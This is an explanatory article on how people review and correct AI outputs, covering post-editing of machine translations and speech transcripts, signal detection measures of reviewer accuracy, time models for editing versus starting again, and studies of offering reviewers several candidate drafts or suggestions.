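# Human correction of AI outputs and how reviewers detect errors

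## What reviewing and correcting an AI output involves

Human correction of AI outputs means checking what an AI system has produced and fixing its errors. Translators correct machine translations, typists correct automatic transcripts, doctors correct drafted reports, and programmers correct generated code. In translation, this is called post-editing. O'Brien (2022) explains in *How to deal with errors in machine translation* that the "post" comes from early systems, where a user submitted a whole text, waited for the machine to translate it, and then edited the result. Regulation has since given this work another purpose. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that laws and ethical guidelines around the world now call for human oversight that reliably lowers the risk of AI in high-risk settings.

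The output, or draft, is what the system produced, and the reviewer is the person who must deal with it. The reviewer may only be able to accept or reject the output, may pick one of several candidates the system offers for the same input, or may edit the draft until it is fit for use. These forms mix in practice. O'Brien describes translators who see suggestions from several translation systems side by side, choose the most useful one and then edit it.

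### Finding an error and repairing it

According to O'Brien, post-editors have to understand both the source sentence and the machine's proposal, identify any errors, devise a fix and carry it out. One of her example sentences, "The cat is very protective of her pups", shows how a reviewer can fail at different steps. The right word is "kittens". One reviewer might miss the error because the sentence is grammatical and "pups" is a real word for young animals. Another might notice that cats do not have pups but change "cat" to "dog", which makes the sentence coherent but takes it further from the source. This second reviewer found the error but failed to repair it, and someone who reads only the finished text cannot tell.

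Both failures occur in real post-editing. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, cite a 2013 study by de Almeida in which post-editors left out essential changes in 11% to 15% of the cases analysed, depending on the language pair, and introduced new errors in about 5%. In their own pilot, five translation students corrected a 385-word text machine-translated from English into Finnish. Most of the edits were correct, but 34% were unnecessary, although the students had been told to keep as much of the machine's text as possible. That percentage comes from a small sample, but *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) also describes editors who rewrote translations that were already adequate and fluent. People who only marked the wrong words did less damage of this kind because they had fewer ways to do it.

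When a finished text contains an error, readers can't tell from the text alone whether the machine made it and the editor missed it, or the editor introduced it. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, therefore annotate each post-edit both for the type of error and for how the edit relates to the machine's text. They also weight errors by severity, scoring a minor error 1, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. A plain error rate, the share of outputs (or words) that are wrong before review, does not account for severity.

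Reviewers also need a standard for what counts as wrong. Translation firms distinguish light post-editing, which asks for a comprehensible text, from full post-editing, which aims at the standard of human translation. O'Brien gives the example of a sentence in which teachers "could be training to integrate languages". Changing "training" to "trained" takes a moment, but a reviewer following the light guidelines would probably leave it alone, which would count as missing an error under the full guidelines. People don't agree much even on whether a sentence is correct. *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which three annotators judged 200 sentences. The agreement scores between pairs of annotators were 0.4, 0.23 and 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

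### Four outcomes of a decision

Once there is a standard, every decision to flag or accept an output falls into one of four cells.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Caught error (a "hit") | Miss |
| Output is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the number of caught errors divided by the number of wrong outputs. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of right outputs. These two rates contain all the information in the table, because the miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate and the correct acceptance rate is 1 minus the false alarm rate. Some papers call a miss "undercorrection" and use "overcorrection" for cases where the reviewer changes an output that was right.

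A test of reviewers has to include both correct and incorrect outputs. If every output is wrong, a reviewer who flags everything without reading scores 100%. In *Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia article on the branch of psychology that supplies measures for such tests, Wixted (2026) calls testing on only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 10% are wrong, and flags 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The system then improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, while the reviewer continues to flag wrong and right outputs at the same rates.

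| Per 1,000 outputs | 10% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Caught | 60 | 6 |
| Missed | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 57% | 11% |

At the lower error rate, about one flag in nine is real. The reviewer is no worse at the task, but there are far more correct outputs to flag by mistake. Percent correct doesn't show this. In the first case, the reviewer decides correctly 91.5% of the time, against 90% for someone who accepts everything unread. In the second, the reviewer scores just under 95% and the person who reads nothing scores 99%, even though the reviewer caught six errors and the other person caught none. The 49 or 50 false alarms waste some minutes if the reviewer looks again and leaves the outputs alone, but they lead to new errors if the reviewer "repairs" the outputs badly.

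### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can raise the detection rate in two quite different ways. One is to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The other is to object more often, which catches more errors and also produces more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, that wrong outputs arouse more of it on average, and that the two ranges overlap, so that some right outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer sets a threshold and flags whatever lies above it. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and the average for right ones. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. With *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, the standard formulas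 are:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 16% becomes roughly −1. A negative *c* means that the reviewer objects readily, and a positive *c* means that the reviewer is reluctant to object. The formulas fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, which happens easily in short tests. The usual remedy is to adjust the count slightly, for example by treating 25 catches out of 25 as 24.5.

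Two reviewers can be equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones but differ in accuracy because one objects more readily. Wixted's comparison of two people in a test of memory for faces applies directly to review. In review terms, the first person catches 84% of the wrong outputs and objects to 16% of the right ones, while the second catches 98% and objects to half of the right ones. Both have a *d′*, a measure of the ability to tell the two apart, of about 2.0. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, however, the first is correct 84% of the time and the second 74%.

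The reviewer in the worked example, with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, has a *d′* of 1.90 and a *c* of 0.70. This reviewer is good at telling errors from correct outputs but markedly reluctant to object. If the same person moved to a neutral criterion with no gain in skill, the model predicts a detection rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 17%. At the 10% error rate, the reviewer would catch 83 errors instead of 60 and raise about 154 false alarms instead of 45. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms, which can't be determined from any measure of skill.

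The design of an interface can shift a reviewer's criterion without anyone noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present among 16 words. Some worked unaided, some received an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all three designs that included a recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34 relative to unaided work, meaning that people needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Knowledge of the task was associated with higher sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion, which suggests that expertise does not protect against this shift. Participants were looking for themes rather than AI errors, and each made only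 20 judgments, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be in ordinary review.

Training can improve people's ability to tell AI outputs from real ones without much changing how readily they answer "AI". *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) studied analysts who learned to identify AI-generated images. The training session showed 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, so the researchers had to rule out that the analysts had just learned to answer "AI" more often. Sensitivity, which measures how well the analysts told the images apart, rose by 0.36. The criterion, which measures their bias toward one answer, moved by a small and statistically insignificant 0.12. However, telling a photograph from a fake is a different task from finding a mistake in a report.

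When a person must pick one of two items, they take the one that seems better and don't have to set a threshold. Wixted accepts percent correct as a fair measure in this case. But if both candidates are wrong, a forced choice gives the reviewer no way to reject both.

### Effort, word errors and confidence

Researchers usually measure the effort of correction in three ways, a division that Koponen and Salmi trace to Krings's work of the 1990s. Temporal effort is the time the correction takes. Technical effort is the number of keystrokes or edits. Cognitive effort is the mental load of spotting errors and working out fixes. Researchers can't observe cognitive effort directly, so they infer it from pauses in typing, eye movements or what people report while they work.

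The measures of effort can diverge. A common measure of technical effort divides the smallest number of word changes needed to turn the draft into the corrected text by the length of the corrected text. In the example of the cat and her pups, the right correction ("pups" to "kittens") and the wrong one ("cat" to "dog") each change one word in eight, so they get the same score. A draft with no edits may have been perfect, or the reviewer may have missed every error. Reading also takes time even when it leads to no edit. Vadehra and colleagues timed eight professional editors over 17,367 sentence corrections and found that deciding whether a sentence needed correction was among the largest influences on the time taken. An estimate of reviewing effort that counts only the edits will therefore be too low.

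The standard measure of transcript quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a doctor dictates the seven words "the patient has no history of asthma". A transcript that reads "the patient has a history of asthma" has one wrong word and an error rate of 14%. One that reads "patient has no history of the asthma" has one missing word and one added word, for an error rate of 29%. The first transcript is the dangerous one because it reverses the doctor's meaning, even though its error rate is half as high. The "correct" transcript can also contain mistakes, because people produce it. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) compares an earlier human transcription of recorded speech with a later, corrected one, and reports a difference of 5% of words in the part examined.

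Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, which estimates how likely the output is to be right. A system is well calibrated if these scores match how often it is right, so that 90% of the outputs it scores at 90% are right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) distinguishes calibration from the ability to rank right outputs above wrong ones, and reviewers need to make the same distinction. A system that scores every output at 90% and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer find the errors. Another system might score all its right outputs at 99% and all its wrong ones at 95%. It is badly calibrated, since none of the outputs it scores at 95% are right, but a reviewer who learned to check everything below 99% would catch every error. Developers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, while fixing poor ranking usually requires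 changing the model or its training.

### How many people check

Chatbot users, rather than professional reviewers, do much of the checking of AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The figures on checking come from 890 usable answers to a single open question. Of these respondents, 75% said they check results at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check. A quarter said they compared the answer with other sources.

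Another 11% said that they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that an output whose only errors are hard to spot would not prompt such a check. All of these figures are also self-reported. The researchers did not test whether respondents could catch known errors, so someone who "always" checks might catch 90% of errors or 10%.

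## Deciding whether to correct the draft or start again

A reviewer can correct a faulty draft or set it aside and do the work from scratch. Which is faster depends mainly on how many errors the draft contains, because the reviewer has to spend time checking every word and fixing each error. Most researchers who timed the two options used speech transcripts and translations, where they could vary the quality of the draft and measure the seconds spent per word.

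### A simple time model

Suppose a reviewer needs *r* seconds to read and check each word of a draft and another *c* seconds to deal with each error, while writing the same text without a draft takes *s* seconds per word. If *e* is the error rate per word, editing takes *r* + *c* × *e* seconds per word. Editing is faster when

*r* + *c* × *e* < *s*, which is the same as *e* < (*s* − *r*) / *c*

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. For example, with the invented values *s* = 2.5, *r* = 0.7 and *c* = 6, the break-even rate is (2.5 − 0.7) / 6, or 30%.

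| Error rate of the draft | Editing time per word | Minutes per 1,000 words | Share of time spent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.70 s | 62 | 19% |
| 30% | 2.50 s | 42 | 28% |
| 10% | 1.30 s | 22 | 54% |
| 5% | 1.00 s | 17 | 70% |
| 1% | 0.76 s | 13 | 92% |
| 0% | 0.70 s | 12 | 100% |

With these inputs, writing 1,000 words from scratch takes 42 minutes. Cutting a draft's error rate from 30% to 10% saves the reviewer 20 minutes, cutting it from 10% to 1% saves another 9, and removing the remaining errors saves one more. At a 1% error rate, reading takes up over 90% of the reviewer's time, and they have to read even a perfect draft because they don't know it is perfect. Further gains in accuracy therefore save little time unless they let the reviewer read less of each draft or skip some drafts.

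### The threshold in transcription

Speech recognition suits this kind of test because a researcher can vary the transcript's quality without changing the recording. In *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, Gaur (2015) hired 160 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to transcribe one-minute clips from TED talks. Gaur produced drafts with word error rates from 15% to 55% by changing how many alternative word sequences the recogniser considered, so the mistakes were ones a recogniser makes in practice. One group of 16 typed from scratch, and nine other groups of 16 each edited drafts at one error rate. Finished transcripts had to have a word error rate below 10%.

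Editing was faster than starting again only when the draft's word error rate was under about 30%. Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) then had 16 people each work on drafts of varying quality and found the same threshold. This matches the worked example but doesn't confirm its inputs, because many other values of *r*, *c* and *s* also give 30%.

Most of the transcribers did not notice when a draft had become too poor to use. The time they took rose until the word error rate reached about 45%, then fell because more people were deleting large parts of the draft and retyping them. According to an accessibility website's summary of Gaur's study, 42.5% of the workers did this when the error rate was above 50%, compared with 7.1% when it was under 30%. So between 30% and 45%, people generally kept editing when starting again would have been quicker. According to the same website's summary of the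 2016 paper, people who had seen good transcripts were less willing to give up on bad ones. If that holds more widely, reviewers who are used to good drafts will be slow to abandon the occasional terrible one.

Checking a sample first takes little time by comparison. With the illustrative inputs, reading 200 words takes 140 seconds, plus the time needed to count the errors. If 60 of the 200 words are wrong, the error rate of the whole draft is probably within about 6 percentage points of 30%, provided that errors are spread evenly through the text. The reader can count only the errors they notice, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

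### Editing against retyping

The fastest method may still leave more errors. In *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues compared four ways of transcribing short passages from TED talks. Their nine participants included skilled transcribers, computer science students and crowd workers. In the first interface, participants typed into an empty box with no draft. In the second, they edited the machine's transcript. In the third, which the researchers call retyping, they could read the transcript above an empty box but had to type every word themselves. The fourth added the same display to the editing interface. In the third and fourth, the display showed words in red where the recogniser was unsure.

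The passages were ones where the recogniser had low confidence. Sperber and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for differences between transcribers, talks and passages, and estimated these averages:

| Method | Word error rate of the result |
|---|---|
| Machine transcript, uncorrected | 17.6% |
| Typing with no draft | 21.2% |
| Editing the draft | 13.1% |
| Editing, with unsure words in red | 13.4% |
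| Retyping with the draft in view | 14.4% |

Typing with no draft gave worse results than leaving the machine's transcript alone, largely because of the crowd workers. The three methods that used the draft did not differ significantly on average, and the red marks made almost no difference to editing. But the more errors a passage of the draft contained, the more of them survived editing. This effect was weaker with retyping for all nine transcribers, and retyping left fewer errors than editing once the draft's error rate exceeded roughly 20% to 30%. Sperber and colleagues suggest that having to type each word keeps the transcriber's attention on it.

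In their timings, editing took 1.81 seconds per word plus 3.90 seconds for each word the editor had to type. Retyping took 0.56 seconds per word plus the same 3.90 seconds for typing, or 4.46 seconds per word, because the transcriber types every word. Both also took up to a second longer on words that the transcriber got wrong. The model's break-even rate is therefore (4.46 − 1.81) / 3.90, or 68%, close to the 67% that the researchers report from a simpler version of their model.

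The 67% figure is more than twice Gaur's threshold. One likely reason is that Gaur required nearly clean transcripts, while Sperber's transcribers could leave errors in and finish sooner. The 67% is also the share of words the editor changed, which can be lower than the share that were wrong, because editors miss errors. Gaur's transcribers may also have needed more time to find their place, since they worked with one-minute clips and Sperber's worked with passages of at most 15 words.

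A transcription service therefore faces a trade-off anywhere from about 30% to 67%. At 30%, Sperber's figures give about 3.0 seconds per word for editing and 4.5 for retyping. Retyping takes 50% longer but produces no more errors than editing. The extra time may be worth paying for with a court record, but probably isn't with searchable notes.

*The Effects of Errors in Speech Transcription* (Bao, Ahmed and Stuerzlinger, 2022) tested about this level of error by adding errors to the output of a speech system that people used to enter set phrases. A 33% rate of added errors did not significantly affect their performance. Comments in the interviews suggested that the choice of phrases might explain this, so the result is weak evidence against a threshold.

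All of these thresholds describe how people work, and they may well still apply to newer recognisers. The drafts have changed much more. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) ran ten recognition models on a clearly spoken German video for *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*. They chose an average transcript for their experiment, and its word error rate was 9.3%. Starting again is now rarely faster for clean recordings in well-supported languages, but noise, strong accents and specialist vocabulary can still raise the error rate.

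### Correcting captions live

In live captioning, reviewers can't take longer over a bad draft. Untrained reviewers can't type the captions from scratch either, because they type far more slowly than people speak. They can only correct as many errors as possible before the text scrolls past.

Kuhn and colleagues had 20 groups of three people, mostly computer science students, correct the captions of a ten-minute video while it played. Every group improved the transcript, and the word error rate fell from 9.3% to 6.2% on average. The 1,381-word draft had about 128 errors, and groups removed on average about 43 more than they introduced. At the illustrative six seconds per error, three people working without a break could have made about 300 corrections during the video, so the time needed to make corrections cannot have been the only limit. Some participants reported getting in each other's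 way, and others had trouble catching up with the video after making a correction. The researchers tried four ways of dividing the work, including taking turns and giving each person a different audio delay, but none was significantly better than the others.

Correcting captions also left the editors little attention for the content. In a quiz afterwards, they answered 4 questions correctly on average, against 5.5 for people who had only watched, and 33 editors said they could not follow the content at all. A student who corrects lecture captions for a deaf classmate will probably miss much of the lecture. Readers may still benefit. In the same study, 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people rated captions with error rates of about 2% and 5% as significantly easier to understand than captions with about 10%, although they did not rate the corrected captions.

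Another way to keep up is to make each correction quicker. Gaur, Metze and Bigham (2016), in *Manipulating Word Lattices to Incorporate Human Corrections*, note that ordinary editing fails in live use because people fall behind. Gaur, Metze and Miao (2015) introduced an alternative in which a viewer who spots an error types only the right word, and the software determines where it belongs in the transcript. This lowers *c* in the model because the viewer no longer has to find and select the wrong word on the screen, but it doesn't help with errors that no viewer notices.

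### Translation quality and editing time

Translation researchers often measure quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation of the same text. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) deliberately weakened an older kind of system, which translated phrase by phrase, to create nine versions with scores between about 25 and 30. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) reports that in this experiment, each additional BLEU point cut editing time by 0.16 seconds per word, or 3% to 4%. The time model predicts this pattern.

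Zouhar and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the neural systems that had since replaced the older kind. Fifteen professional translators edited Czech translations that 13 systems had made from English texts. Some documents came with a human translation instead, which the translators could not tell apart from the machine translations, and others came with no translation. Better systems led to fewer changes but did not reliably save time.

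| Starting point | BLEU | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | – | 3.17 |
| System M08 | 36.4 | 4.10 |
| Google | 37.6 | 4.52 |
| System M01 | 25.4 | 5.13 |
| No draft | – | 6.00 |
| System M11 | 37.4 | 8.01 |
| System M06 | 35.7 | 8.25 |

Drafts from M01, the system with the lowest BLEU score, were faster to edit than those from several of the highest-scoring systems. Editing drafts from six of the 13 systems took at least as long as translating from scratch. Each extra point of BLEU was associated with 0.04 seconds more editing time per word across all the systems, but 0.51 seconds less among the top eight. Zouhar and colleagues take this inconsistency as a sign that the relationship is weak, and advise translation companies not to expect small gains in BLEU to save much time.

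Part of the scatter may come from the translators. Only one person edited each version of each document, so a single slow editor could raise a system's average considerably. Some translators also took breaks mid-document, so the researchers capped the thinking time they counted, and they acknowledge that the choice of cap greatly affected the results. The experiment is better evidence against a simple rule linking BLEU to editing time than for any ranking of the systems.

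The row for human translations is the most useful one for estimating how much time a better system could save. Professionals still spent 3.17 seconds per word on these translations, 53% of the time they needed with no draft. They spent part of that time making changes, as they did with the other drafts. Even a draft of professional quality therefore saved slightly less than half the time under these working conditions.

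The instructions also affected editing time. In a second stage, other professionals reviewed the edited texts, along with some unedited drafts from system M11. They were told to fix only true errors and leave matters of taste alone. They spent 3.96 seconds per word on the unedited M11 drafts, about half what the first group spent on drafts from the same system. The groups were different people, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. But a manager who wants to know whether editing saves time needs to decide how good the finished text must be before timing anyone.

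### Drafts from language models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) tested how translators' speed changes with the size of the language model they use. The experiment involved 300 professional translators and 1,800 short tasks from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. After a first task without help, each translator worked either alone or with one of 13 language models. Three experienced translators graded every text from 1 to 7, and a grade of 6 or more earned a bonus.

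Tasks took 601 seconds on average without a model and 414 seconds with one, a saving of 31%. Among translators who had a model, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it cut the time by a further 12.3%, or about 51 seconds, and raised the grade by 0.25 points. Translators who had taken longer than the median on the first task saved 21.1% per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster half. A plausible reason, based on the time model, is that someone who writes slowly has a high *s*, so even a mediocre draft helps, and if they also fix errors slowly, each error that a better model avoids saves them more time. Two colleagues can therefore have different break-even rates for the same draft.

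Merali's results can't supply a break-even rate, however. The translators had access to a model and could use it as they liked, whereas the time model assumes that everyone edits a finished draft. Merali also ranked the models by training compute and did not measure their error rates. The largest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. (*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, moves on to consulting, data analysis and management tasks.)

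A more recent experiment also leaves the question open. Shao and Zhu (2025), in *The assistance role of LLMs and NMT in student translators' Chinese–English post-editing*, had 30 students edit machine translations with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or the translation program DeepL. The students who used language models produced texts with fewer errors, but editing times did not differ significantly between the groups. With ten students in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only a large difference. Youdao, a conventional translation program, produced all the drafts, so the experiment tested language models as editing assistants and not as writers of the draft.

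None of these experiments timed people editing a language model's draft with a known error rate, but an organisation that needs the break-even rate can measure it with a small trial. Reviewers get correct drafts, drafts with a known number of errors and tasks with no draft, in random order and without being told which drafts are correct. The time per word on correct drafts gives *r*, the extra time on faulty drafts divided by the number of errors gives *c*, and the time per word on tasks with no draft gives *s*. For example, if reviewers took 2 seconds per word on correct drafts, 3 on drafts with errors in 5% of their words and 4 with no draft, *c* would be (3 − 2) / 0.05, or 20 seconds, and the break-even rate would be (4 − 2) / 20, or 10%. The trial should also count the errors that reviewers miss, because skimming makes editing look faster than it is.

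### Where the model fails

Using a single value for *c* assumes that all errors take equally long to correct. Replacing a misheard word may take three seconds, while a paragraph based on a misreading of its source may have to be rewritten. In the illustrative example, the break-even rate is 60% if *c* is 3 and 12% if *c* is 15. It can therefore be better to correct one draft and start again on another with the same error rate. Modern systems get most of the small things right, so the remaining errors may well be the ones that take longer to correct, although none of the experiments above tested this.

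Errors also cluster. The machine transcripts in Sperber's experiment had a word error rate of 11.3% overall, but the rate was 2.5% in some passages and 21.2% in low-confidence ones. One decision for the whole document doesn't account for these differences. Suppose nine tenths of the words in a text have an error rate of 4.4% and the remaining tenth has a rate of 60%, for an average of about 10%. With the illustrative inputs, editing everything takes 1.30 seconds per word. Editing the good part and rewriting the bad part takes 1.12 seconds per word, or a little more if the reviewer has to read the bad part to recognise it.

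The assumption that reading speed stays the same is harder to fix. In the earlier example of the asthma patient, changing "a history" back to "no history" takes a second or two. But the sentence reads well with the error in it, so finding the error means comparing every word with the recording. Errors hidden in fluent text so raise *r*, the time spent on every word, more than they raise *c*. If careful checking takes 1.5 seconds per word instead of 0.7, the break-even rate falls from 30% to 17%. If it takes 2.5 seconds, as long as writing afresh, editing saves no time at any error rate. Checking a summary of a long report can take nearly as long as writing one, because the reviewer has to read the report to know whether the summary omits anything important.

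The reviewer can avoid spending this time by reading quickly, which appears in the model as a time saving even though quality falls. Vadehra and colleagues found that editors spend much of their time deciding whether to correct a sentence, and this is the step a hurried reviewer cuts short.

Finally, the model compares only times, which is enough only if both routes produce the same text. In transcription they nearly should, because there is one right answer, but Sperber's editors still kept more of the draft's errors than people who retyped the words. A report or an essay has many acceptable versions. Someone who edits a draft of one inherits its structure, selection of facts and emphasis, and may never question those choices while correcting it sentence by sentence. They can remove every error and still end up with an argument they would not have made themselves. None of the timing experiments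 measured this effect, so its size is unknown. It matters most when the organisation is paying for the reviewer's own judgment, as with a medical opinion or a policy recommendation. In those cases, faster editing is a poor reason to start from the machine's draft.

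## Offering the reviewer several candidates

A system can offer the reviewer several candidates for the same input instead of a single draft. One candidate may be right where another is wrong, and differences between them may alert the reviewer to a doubtful point. Both benefits depend on the candidates making different mistakes.

Systems produce candidates in several ways. Speech recognisers and translation programs often use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial outputs as it works and ends with a ranked list. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so running the same prompt again can give a different answer. An organisation can also send one input to several models. Some editing tools suggest a replacement for just one phrase in the draft.

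### How often a right candidate is available

Suppose a reviewer sees three candidates, each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of cases, so at least one is right 97% of the time. In practice, candidates from one model share its gaps, and a mumbled word or an ambiguous sentence can mislead several models at once. If all three are wrong in 24% of cases, at least one is right only 76% of the time. Testing the candidates one at a time wouldn't reveal this difference, because each is still right 70% of the time.

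Model developers often report a score called pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of *k* candidates passes the tests. In *Better Together?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) note that developers allowed 25 candidates when they evaluated TransCoder, which translates code between programming languages, and 100 for Codex, the model behind GitHub Copilot at the time. An engineer can't review 100 translations, and in real translation work there are often no tests to pick out the right one. A pass@k score is therefore an upper limit on what a reviewer could achieve by choosing among the *k* candidates.

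Suppose a reviewer picks a right candidate 80% of the time when the set contains both right and wrong ones. With independent errors, all three candidates are right in 34% of cases and the set is mixed in 63%, so the reviewer ends up with a right answer 85% of the time. With shared errors, assume that each candidate is the only wrong one in another 6% of cases. All three are then right in 58% of cases and the set is mixed in 18%, so the reviewer ends up with a right answer 72% of the time. Always taking the first candidate would give a right answer 70% of the time, and a reviewer who chose well in fewer than two thirds of the mixed sets would do worse than that.

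Reading the candidates also takes time. At the illustrative speeds used earlier for editing, reading and checking a 100-word candidate takes 70 seconds, and writing the text from scratch takes 250. The table assumes that the reviewer always recognises a right candidate and writes the text from scratch if none is right.

| Average time per text | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Check one candidate | 145 s | 145 s |
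| Check up to three, stopping at a right one | 104 s | 168 s |
| Read all three before choosing | 217 s | 270 s |

Another candidate is worth reading if its chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were wrong, is higher than the reading time divided by the writing time. Here that threshold is 70 / 250, or 28%. With independent errors, the chance is 70%. With the shared errors, the second candidate is right in only 6 of every 30 cases where the first is wrong, or 20%, and the third is never right when the first two are wrong. If repairing a wrong draft is quicker than rewriting it, the extra candidate has to be right even more often to be worth reading.

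### Choosing words from a list

Single words are quick to read, so a list of alternatives should work well for them. *Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces* (Suhm, Myers and Waibel, 2001) tested this with 15 people who dictated newspaper sentences to a recogniser that got about 75% of the words right. Participants could correct an error by choosing from a list of alternatives. Depending on the test condition, they could also repeat the words, spell them aloud, write them with a pen or type them.

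The right word was among the top six alternatives only 24% of the time. The next table combines the input speeds, waiting times and success rates that the researchers estimated from nine of the participants. The last column shows the time per attempt divided by the success rate.

| Method | Seconds per attempt | Success rate | Seconds per corrected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 6.1 | 84% | 7 |
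| Spelling aloud | 7.8 | 80% | 10 |
| Handwriting | 7.8 | 71% | 11 |
| Saying it again | 8.7 | 36% | 24 |
| Choosing from the list | 5.6 | 21% | 27 |

Choosing from the list took the least time per attempt but the most time per corrected word. Someone who checked the list first and typed the word when the list failed would have needed about 11 seconds on average, compared with 7 for typing straight away. To break even, the list would have had to contain the right word about 77% of the time. Participants came to a similar conclusion through experience. Over the sessions, they used the list and repeated the words less, and used spelling and handwriting more.

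Recognisers have improved greatly since 2001, but higher accuracy doesn't show how often the list contains the right word when the first choice is wrong. A designer has to measure that rate separately, because people need the list only in those cases.

Phone keyboards suggest words before the typist has finished them, and here too the time spent looking can cancel the time saved by typing less. In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, Quinn and Zhai (2016) had people copy text with suggestions that appeared always, never or only when they were probable enough. People pressed fewer keys when suggestions appeared more often, and preferred this, but were slower on average. A likely reason, given in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026), is that phone typists already divide their attention between the keyboard and the text, and the list of suggestions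 adds a third place to look.

Other experiments did find a gain in speed. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) found that people entered image captions faster with suggestions, although fast typists gained less. Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) reported in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption* that very accurate suggestions increased speed on phones and tablets but not on desktop computers. A plausible explanation is that most people type quickly on a full keyboard, so a suggestion saves them less time than it takes to read.

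Longer suggestions can also give people ideas. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (2021), Buschek and colleagues had 156 people write emails with zero, one, three or six phrase suggestions at a time. They concluded that multiple suggestions helped people work out what to write but made them less efficient, and that non-native English writers seemed to benefit more. However, suggestions can make writing less original. The captions that Arnold and colleagues collected were shorter when people had suggestions, and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted.

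### Comparing whole drafts

Weisz and colleagues had 32 software engineers translate two small Java programs into Python, with 30 minutes for each. The engineers did one translation alone and the other with help from TransCoder. Half received one machine translation and the other half five.

Finished programs contained 0.31 errors per line when engineers had one or more machine-translated drafts and 0.63 when they had none. Having five drafts instead of one made no detectable difference to the error rate or to the share of the program translated correctly, but engineers found the work more demanding and more frustrating with five.

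| | One draft | Five drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the program translated correctly | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| Mental demand (out of 20) | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Frustration (out of 20) | 4.9 | 9.1 |

Nine of the 16 engineers who were given five drafts said five was too many, and only three of the 16 given one draft wanted more. One engineer found the work faster with the drafts but said, "my mind was very stressed to compare all the options".

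Weisz and colleagues had prepared better and worse sets of translations. In the better sets, the single draft already had as few errors per line as the best of the five drafts. In the worse sets, some of the five were clearly better than the single draft. For one program, the five had between 0.37 and 0.60 errors per line, and the single draft had 0.60. But all five got the same share of that program's parts right, 58%, so they may have failed on the same parts. The quality of the drafts affected the number of errors in the finished programs much more than the number of drafts did. Finished programs had 0.22 errors per line with the better sets and 0.40 with the worse ones.

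The engineers may also have gained so little because of how they used the five drafts. Some lost code or documentation while copying pieces from several drafts. Another engineer chose one draft, checked it against the Java line by line, and consulted the other drafts when an error had no obvious fix. This approach limits the extra reading to places where another draft might help. The experiment did not compare the two approaches, and with 16 people in each group it could have missed a modest benefit from having more drafts.

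### Suggested replacements for single phrases

An editing tool can further reduce how much the reviewer reads by offering an alternative only for a phrase that may be wrong. In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight professional translators who corrected machine translations from English into Dutch. Each translator edited eight texts of about 200 words, four news and four biomedical, with two texts in each of four conditions.

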